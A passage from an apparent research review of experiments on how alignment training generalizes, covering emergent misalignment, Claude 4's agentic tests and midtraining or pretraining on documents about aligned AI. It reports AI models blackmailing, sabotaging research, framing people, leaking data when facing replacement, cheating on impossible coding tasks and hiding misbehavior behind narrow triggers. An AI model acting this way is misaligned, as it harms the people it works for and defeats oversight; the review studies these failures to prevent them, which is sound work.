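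But drift can't be the whole explanation. In the matched controls, the same amount of training on good, model-written replies produced almost no misalignment, so the content of the bad replies evidently matters too. It may matter less for subtler traits, where average drift alone predicted the side effects of fine-tuning fairly well (a correlation of 0.58).

Attempts to prevent emergent misalignment also suggest that broad misalignment is related to misalignment that appears only with a narrow trigger. Domingues and colleagues report that existing methods reduce emergent misalignment but don't remove it, and that some produce models that pass standard tests yet misbehave when a prompt contains the right contextual cue. In the earlier calculation, good replies on other topics would favor the character who is malicious only about code, so the model would look safe on most questions while still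 being malicious about code.

### Whether good behavior spreads as widely

Fine-tuning on a few good examples might improve a model's behavior broadly, just as a few bad ones can worsen it. Wang and colleagues found something like this when they repaired a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Further training on 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. Training on good health advice instead, a different topic from the original training, reduced them to 0.5 percent in the same number of steps. But GPT-4o had behaved well before it was trained on insecure code, so the repair may have restored old behavior without teaching anything new.

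A model that already behaves well is also a poor choice for comparing how broadly good and bad training generalize. It already assigns high probability to good replies, so training on them changes little, and its behavior has more room to get worse than to improve. We would therefore expect bad training to look more powerful even if both kinds generalized equally well.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, avoided this problem by starting with a version of Mistral 7B that they had trained only to be helpful, which gave harmful replies to 92.1 percent of harmful requests. They then trained copies on 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 safety examples. Each copy's safety examples covered many kinds of harm, only harassment, or only illegal acts. For each of these three options, they used four sets of written principles,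 based on consequentialism, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics and subordination to humans. The table shows the range of harmful replies across the four sets.

| Safety examples | Chemical and biological requests | Misinformation requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Harassment only | 31.9–44.3% | 9.3–51.9% | 18.5–35.8% |
| Illegal acts only | 4.8–14.3% | 13.3–28.9% | 9.5–19.4% |
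| Many kinds | 7.6–13.8% | 3.0–24.1% | 4.4–15.8% |

Del Pinal and colleagues removed chemical and biological examples from the harassment data and misinformation examples from the data on illegal acts, so performance on those removed topics is the fairest test of generalization. Averaged over the four sets of principles, harassment-only training achieved about 67 percent of the reduction in chemical and biological harm that broad training did. For misinformation, training on illegal acts achieved about 86 percent. Narrow safety training therefore generalized substantially, but broader coverage still helped, especially against the most dangerous requests.

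The principles also carried over. After harassment-only training, the model with consequentialist principles agreed with 84 percent of utilitarian statements and 32 percent of duty-based ones. The model with duty-based principles agreed with 35 percent of the utilitarian statements and 96 percent of the duty-based ones.

All the safety tests were harmful chat requests, however. A model that had become more likely to refuse anything would also do well on them, as would a model that had learned to refuse only in chat. The experiment shows that refusal can spread from one topic to another, which is easier than spreading from chat to a database tool. (The next section covers training on ethical advice that carried over to agents.)

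In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI ran a more demanding test. They continued training a model with reinforcement learning, but replaced 5 percent of the usual data with health conversations in which they rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. This model scored higher than an otherwise identical one on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and its average gain across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on one evaluation.

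The table shows four of the evaluations. Higher scores mean better behavior. The last column gives the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible, assuming that the maximum score is 1.

| Evaluation | Without health data | With health data | Share of room used |
|---|---|---|---|
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 | 23% |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 | 72% |
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | 31% |
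| Not deceiving in written-out reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 | 17% |

The gain on general misalignment, the measure closest to the research on emergent misalignment, was not statistically significant. The large gain in coding is more persuasive, because health conversations look nothing like impossible coding tasks. When Jagadeesh and colleagues instead left health and science out of the new data, scores on health evaluations still improved.

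Their data was narrow in topic, but it rewarded honesty and caution, which are general traits, and graders scored each reply against criteria written for the trait. The insecure-code dataset, by contrast, taught one specific behavior and contained no mention of malice. The closest good equivalent is secure code, but nobody would expect training already aligned models on it to reveal much.

There is also only modest evidence that good behavior is a single trait that training could strengthen. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models on many alignment evaluations and found that scores on different evaluations had an average correlation of only 0.107. That is more than chance would produce, but a model that does well on one evaluation may still do badly on another.

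Fine-tuning a model for a desirable trait can also change its other behavior in unwanted ways. In all three models that Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned, training for cooperation increased compliance with harmful requests, by an average of 0.84 standard deviations on their scale. Training a model to claim that it is sentient increased self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations. Cooperation and compliance both involve going along with what someone wants, so the models may have learned a broader trait than the researchers intended.

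We can't easily predict such effects from experiments on bad behavior, such as training a model to be power-seeking and seeing which harmless traits change with it. That would work if training trait A shifted trait B as much as training B shifts A. But the correlation between the two directions was only 0.18 for fine-tuning, though it was 0.56 for reinforcement learning.

Evidence is mixed on whether good behavior protects a model from later bad training. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that models with better behavior from pretraining still became misaligned after narrow harmful fine-tuning. But Jagadeesh and colleagues found that a model they trained for beneficial traits across many topics held up better than their baseline after training on unsafe medical replies. They say more work is needed to isolate the cause.

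To compare good and bad training directly, researchers could start with a model whose behavior can either improve or worsen, such as one that gives harmful replies to half of all harmful requests. They could train one copy on good replies to a narrow set of prompts and another on bad replies to the same prompts. For each copy, they could measure the change in behavior as a share of the largest possible change, then divide the share on other topics by the share on the trained topic. In the experiments by Del Pinal and colleagues, this ratio was about 0.64 for training on harassment and testing on chemical and biological requests. If bad training produced a clearly higher ratio from the same starting point, misbehavior would generalize more readily than good behavior. A similar ratio would suggest that the apparent asymmetry comes mostly from starting with models that already behave well.

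## Experiments that change the training data to widen generalization

Researchers can test the proposed explanations by changing what a model trains on and measuring how it behaves in situations the data leaves out. Each explanation predicts that some changes will widen generalization more than others.

| Explanation | What should help in a new situation | What should help little |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | More safety examples of any kind | Better replies to the same number of prompts |
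| Too little coverage | Examples from the new type of situation | More examples from familiar types |
| Superficial alignment, read as selecting a format | Examples in the new format | Chat examples, if the new situation involves tools |
| Shallow alignment | Examples of stopping partway through a harmful reply | Documents that contain no assistant replies |
| Small weight changes | Training that changes the weights more | New data that changes them equally little |
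| Shortcuts | Data that separates the intended rule from incidental cues | More examples that fit both |

The pretraining-prior hypothesis extends the coverage explanation. It holds that in situations post-training doesn't cover, a model does what pretraining taught it to expect of an AI. In the earlier formula for the overall rate of good behavior,

$$G = cp + (1-c)q$$

new types of example raise $c$, the share of situations the data covers. If the hypothesis is right, documents that describe AIs behaving well should raise $q$, the rate of good behavior everywhere else, without covering any new situation.

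### Three hypotheses about Claude 4

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail largely because their safety data had a gap, so the models fell back on their pretraining prior. They also considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, or whether it was a side effect of training for other skills.

On this account, Claude treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, though the rate was still fairly high under its own name. This difference would be expected if the model returns to its prior whenever it isn't playing Claude, but also if safety training had taught it to use the name as a cue for safe behavior.

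A second experiment changed the prior directly. The researchers had a model write fictional stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on generic chat transcripts. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less than one trained only on the transcripts, even though the stories didn't cover blackmail or the other tests.

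Their case against the other two hypotheses is weaker. They point out that misalignment kept falling during reinforcement learning, even in a baseline model without the new data. But the run they describe used only environments that target harmlessness. It is evidence that this training didn't reward blackmail, but it is little evidence of whether training for coding or other skills encouraged it.

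### Good outcomes and good reasons

The researchers first tried to fix the problem by training on near-copies of the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which, according to a judge model, the assistant never took the unethical option.

They then generated new replies with extra instructions in the system prompt, telling the model, for example, to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, and deleted the instructions before training. In these replies, the model was more likely to discuss its ethics and values, whereas in the earlier ones it often just ignored the unethical option. The table gives the average misalignment rate across three tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

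| Added training data | Tokens | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies with good outcomes | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More near-copies with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The two datasets were about the same size, so data volume can't explain the difference between 15 and 3 percent. The researchers also got similar results when they cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts and repeated some of the measurements. Simple coverage can't explain the difference either, because both datasets included situations almost identical to the test.

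Training data can limit generalization by leaving the reason for a behavior underspecified. Suppose an agent finds an email about an executive's affair and goes on sorting the mail. The agent may be following a rule against blackmail, but it may also have overlooked the opportunity or judged that blackmail wouldn't work this time. If the agent explains that threatening someone with private information is wrong, only the first interpretation fits.

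Another possible explanation is that the second dataset differed more from the model's existing behavior. If Sonnet 4 behaved as well on the training scenarios as on the tests, it already avoided the unethical option 78 percent of the time, so the first dataset mostly repeated what it would have done anyway. For the choice alone, a transcript that avoids the unethical option has a loss of $-\ln 0.78 \approx 0.25$, compared with about 3 for a choice the model would make 5 percent of the time. The replies generated with extra instructions were less typical of the model, which gave it more to learn whether or not the ethical reasoning mattered. Training on equally untypical replies with irrelevant reasons would help to separate the two explanations, but Kutasov and colleagues don't report such a test.

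Evidence from outside Anthropic also supports training on reasons, but it has a similar weakness. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) had several copies of a model discuss how five safety policies applied to each of 5,000 prompts, most of them harmful. Another copy then removed repetitive or deceptive reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on the resulting reasoning and replies, and compared them with models fine-tuned on ordinary safe replies. The tests included real users' unsafe prompts from another source and more than 3,000 disguised requests. They report that training on reasoning significantly improved safety in new situations. But the ordinary replies came from existing datasets, while the models in the discussion wrote the others, so the two training sets differed in the quality of their replies as well as in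 the reasoning.

### Advice that carried over to agents

In the last row of the table, the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be able to act with less human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests faster responses for actions that are easy to reverse. Nobody threatens to replace Claude, and it has no tools.

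Training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies. If post-training only selected a format, the advice should have done little for an agent with access to email. The result fits the "pointing" reading of superficial alignment, in which a few chat examples connect behavior to a judgment the model can already make.

The quality of the advice was essential. Claude had rewritten each reply to match the relevant part of its constitution, and without this step misalignment was 19 percent, barely below the original 22 percent. Skipping a similar revision of the users' questions raised misalignment only to 2 percent, an increase within the margin of error.

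The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehavior than the three tests. It scored better than models trained on either amount of near-copies. Near-copies generalized poorly in a released model too. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on them, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

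Still, the advice was closer to the tests than its format suggests. To create it, the researchers described the behavior that worried them, a model taking extreme action to advance its interests, and had Claude derive relevant principles from the constitution. The dataset therefore covered the relevant principle but not the setting. The researchers also compared many datasets on the same three tests, so the best one's score is probably slightly inflated, which makes the wider assessment better evidence.

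### Documents about how Claude should behave

The researchers then tried to teach the constitution more fully through synthetic document training. They had Claude write blog posts, podcast transcripts, academic papers and stories consistent with the constitution, then trained a base model on these documents before giving it a small amount of generic chat training. With a large, well-constructed set of documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, the largest amount they tested.

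If post-training covers nothing like the blackmail scenario, the good-behavior rate there is the formula's $q$, which rose from 0.35 to 0.81. Suppose training covers 90 percent of the situations a model meets, and the model behaves well in 99 percent of those and at rate $q$ in the rest. The overall failure rate would then fall from 7.4 to 2.8 percent, with no change in coverage.

We can't tell how much of the gain came from a better prior. Documents about the constitution describe how AIs behave, but they also explain principles, and a model could apply those principles without changing what it expects of AIs. Adding about 12,000 stories to the mix reduced misalignment by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The characters in these stories handle criticism calmly or set healthy boundaries, often in ordinary difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether that theme mattered or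 whether any stories about a kind, ethical AI would have worked as well.

The researchers also converted the documents into chats in which a user asks about Claude's values and the assistant replies with the same information. Models learned the facts better from the documents than from the chats, but the difference was smaller on open-ended questions, which test behavior more than recall. The researchers suggest that models acquire knowledge mostly from documents and learn how to use it mostly from chat.

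Models that recalled the constitution more accurately also resorted to blackmail less often, so they hadn't simply memorized the text. But they hadn't fully adopted it either, since they gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. This difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Tools that the model never needed

Another experiment started with reinforcement learning environments in which a user made a harmful chat request with a short system prompt or none. The researchers added only tool definitions and more varied system prompts, and left the user's message unchanged. The tools were never useful, and a human user was always present.

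Mixing in these environments made misalignment on the three tests fall faster. If no training request includes tools, a model can learn to refuse based on the absence of tools as easily as on any other feature of the chat setting. Adding tools to some requests makes that cue useless. The result therefore supports both the coverage and the shortcut explanations, although the tools and the system prompts changed together. The effect was also modest. The post's results section describes the improvement as small but statistically significant, although its introduction calls the reduction substantial.

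Kutasov and colleagues separately tested whether the advantage from training on constitution documents persists through further reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on the documents, and gave all four further reinforcement learning. Those three kept their advantage. Because the reinforcement learning also targeted harmlessness, this was an easier test than months of training on code would be.

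### One set of cheese preferences, two values

The advice experiment changed the data in several ways at once, whereas *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) kept the examples of behavior identical. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training, and a model spec is a document describing how a developer wants its models to behave.

Researchers wrote two specs that justify the same preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec bases them on a liking for affordable things, the other on a liking for American things. For each spec, they trained a Llama 3.1-8B base model on documents about it, then fine-tuned both models on the same chats about cheese. The first model then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents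 but not the cheese chats showed weaker effects.

If training worked like updating on evidence, the odds between the two values after the cheese data $D$ would be

$$\frac{P(\text{affordable} \mid D)}{P(\text{American} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{affordable})}{P(D \mid \text{American})} \times \frac{P(\text{affordable})}{P(\text{American})}$$

Both values predict the cheese preferences equally well, so the first fraction on the right is 1. A million more chats about cheese would leave the odds unchanged, while the documents change the last fraction. This is the cleanest evidence that the examples alone don't determine how far, or in what direction, a behavior generalizes. (It concerns a toy preference in one small model, though the researchers repeated the training four times.)

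They then applied the method to an email agent that learns it may be replaced and has a chance to leak company data or endanger an employee. The spec covered fear of termination, the dangers of ends-justify-the-means reasoning, and Buddhist ideas about impermanence. After document training, they trained the models on single chat exchanges without tools. Misalignment fell from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. Chat examples with written-out reasoning but no documents reduced it only to 48 and 14 percent, respectively. Neither the documents nor the chat examples alone came close to the combined result.

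The advantage of adding documents depends on how much chat data there is. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the chat examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer chat examples for similar results. But on Qwen3-32B, chat examples with reasoning caught up at the largest sizes, where both methods approached zero misalignment and the test could no longer measure a difference between them. This catching up is one of the few results that support the data-volume explanation, because the additional examples were still single chat exchanges.

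A third experiment compared three specs that shared five rules. One stated only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added many more detailed rules, matched in length to the reasons. Both additions improved generalization, so wider coverage helped even without explanations. Adding reasons did more than adding rules to stop models from twisting a safety rule into a justification for harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20 percent of cases with the bare rules, 12 percent with more rules and 2 percent with reasons.

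### Fictional AIs in the pretraining data

*Alignment Pretraining* tested the prior from the beginning of training. It trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same web text, with different amounts of material about AI. For two of the models, about 1 percent of the data was synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, about AIs in high-stakes situations. In the test, each model chose between an aligned and a misaligned action. For some questions, the training data included documents about similar scenarios, about 2,800 per question on average. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

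| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding aligned documents as good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. It worked equally well on questions without matching documents, so the effect generalized across topics, although the held-out questions had the same two-option format. After identical post-training, and with a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, versus 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last 1 percent of base-model training was nearly as effective.

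The closest independent replication is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026. It trained models the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same documents, then applied reinforcement learning on math, code and other reasoning tasks. On the original questions, models trained on aligned documents did best and those trained on misaligned documents did worst, though the differences were smaller.

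On tests less similar to the documents, the difference mostly disappeared. On most chat tests, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents had similar results, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. The misaligned documents worked better on one test of concern for human well-being, and the aligned documents worked better on a chat version of the blackmail scenario. On tests with tools or impossible coding tasks, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly.

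This counts against a simple version of the pretraining-prior hypothesis. If models just imitated the AIs they have read about, documents about deceptive AIs should have made behavior worse. The researchers suggest that both sets of documents might have made alignment failures more salient, which could help a model learn good behavior during reinforcement learning.

Two differences make the result easier to reconcile with model spec midtraining. OpenAI deliberately left safety training out of its pipeline, so the documents weren't combined with examples of good behavior, and Li and colleagues found that documents had much less effect without such examples. The fictional scenarios also didn't systematically set out the principles of a spec.

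### How far the positive results reach

Most of the evidence that chat data or documents can improve agents comes from Anthropic and its collaborators. Kutasov and two colleagues also worked on model spec midtraining, so the two studies aren't independent, but the midtraining study used open-weight models that others can test. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may depend on details of Anthropic's training that they haven't documented. No outside group appears to have published a replication of the advice experiment.

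Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI found that rewarding honesty and caution in health conversations reduced cheating on impossible coding tasks. This is the closest support from another developer. They used reinforcement learning instead of written advice, so their work is a poor replication, but it shows that transfer from chat to quite different tasks isn't unique to Claude.

Another problem is that Claude models since Opus 4.5 have scored zero, the best possible score, on the agentic misalignment tests, so these tests can't show whether newer training is better. As Kutasov and colleagues say, a score of zero also doesn't establish that a model would behave well in scenarios nobody has written.

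### Safety data before post-training

Other researchers put safety data into pretraining or midtraining mainly to make safe behavior survive later training. Their tests mostly use harmful requests in text, so they provide stronger evidence about whether safe behavior persists than about how broadly it generalizes.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters on text in which a label before each sentence marked it as good or bad. A model could then learn from offensive text but avoid imitating it when prompted with the "good" label. Its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. Applying the labels only in later fine-tuning was much less effective, even when the fine-tuning used 1.6 billion tokens.

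*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) extended this to models with 1.7 billion parameters. After the same safety fine-tuning, models with and without safety pretraining both complied with almost no harmful requests. Their compliance rates diverged after the researchers fine-tuned them on grade-school math.

| Pretraining data | Harmful compliance after math training |
|---|---|
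| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus unsafe text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| Refusals of harmful requests also added | 25.1% |
| Moral education also added | 20.0% |

Tags that mark unsafe passages lowered the rate to about 8 percent. Adding similar tags only during fine-tuning left it at about 30 percent. Removing unsafe text raised the rate, perhaps because a model that has never read about a harm is less able to recognize it. As in the Claude experiments, adding explanations of why something is harmful helped more than refusals alone. But Maini and colleagues added each kind of data to the previous mix, so the contribution of each may depend on the order in which they were added.

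An outside group confirmed that the released safety-pretrained model stayed safer than its ordinary counterpart after fine-tuning, but found it much less capable. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tested both models after equivalent safety training. Math fine-tuning raised harmful compliance from 0.16 to 0.80 percent in the safety-pretrained model and from 2.58 to 14.16 percent in the ordinary one. But the safety-pretrained model scored only 26.6 percent on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25 percent, compared with 49.6 percent for the ordinary model. Maini and colleagues had reported no loss of performance on standard benchmarks. A model this weak may sometimes fail to help with a harmful request because it lacks the ability.

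Weakness doesn't fully explain the persistence, however. Shang and colleagues trained the ordinary model to match the safety-pretrained model's next-token probabilities on the ordinary model's own replies. The resulting model kept its general ability, and its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose to only 5.16 percent after math fine-tuning. The advantage disappeared when a fifth or more of the later training data was harmful.

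In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach safety and general reasoning together. For each harmful or ordinary prompt, a base model wrote the user's goal, the relevant knowledge, the possible consequences and a reasoned reply. The model then trained on about 200 million tokens of this material.

In one of their experiments with Qwen3-4B, using the reasoning data for SFT left harmful compliance at 22.8 percent, while using the same data for midtraining reduced it to 7.5 percent. Both kinds of training started from the same base model, so the order of stages can't explain the gap. One difference between them is that midtraining counts every token in the loss, including the user's request. SFT did better with a smaller set of the model's own replies that included reasoning, which reduced the rate to 10.8 percent.

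Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on the data from *Safety Pretraining* or *Alignment Pretraining*, then applied SFT. The table compares SFT on an equal mix of safety and general examples with SFT on general examples alone.

| Data added before SFT | Harmful compliance, mixed SFT | Harmful compliance, general SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 13.6% |
| *Safety Pretraining* | 7.7% | 17.3% |
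| *Alignment Pretraining* | 7.3% | 14.5% |
| *Safety Mid-Training* | 5.5% | 7.6% |

The two older datasets helped only when later training also included safety examples. The researchers added the data to a finished base model and were comparing it with their own method, so this isn't a full replication of either study. Reinforcement learning on general tasks alone, rather than mixed training, left the model with safety midtraining 1.4 points less safe and the ordinary model 13.2 points less safe.
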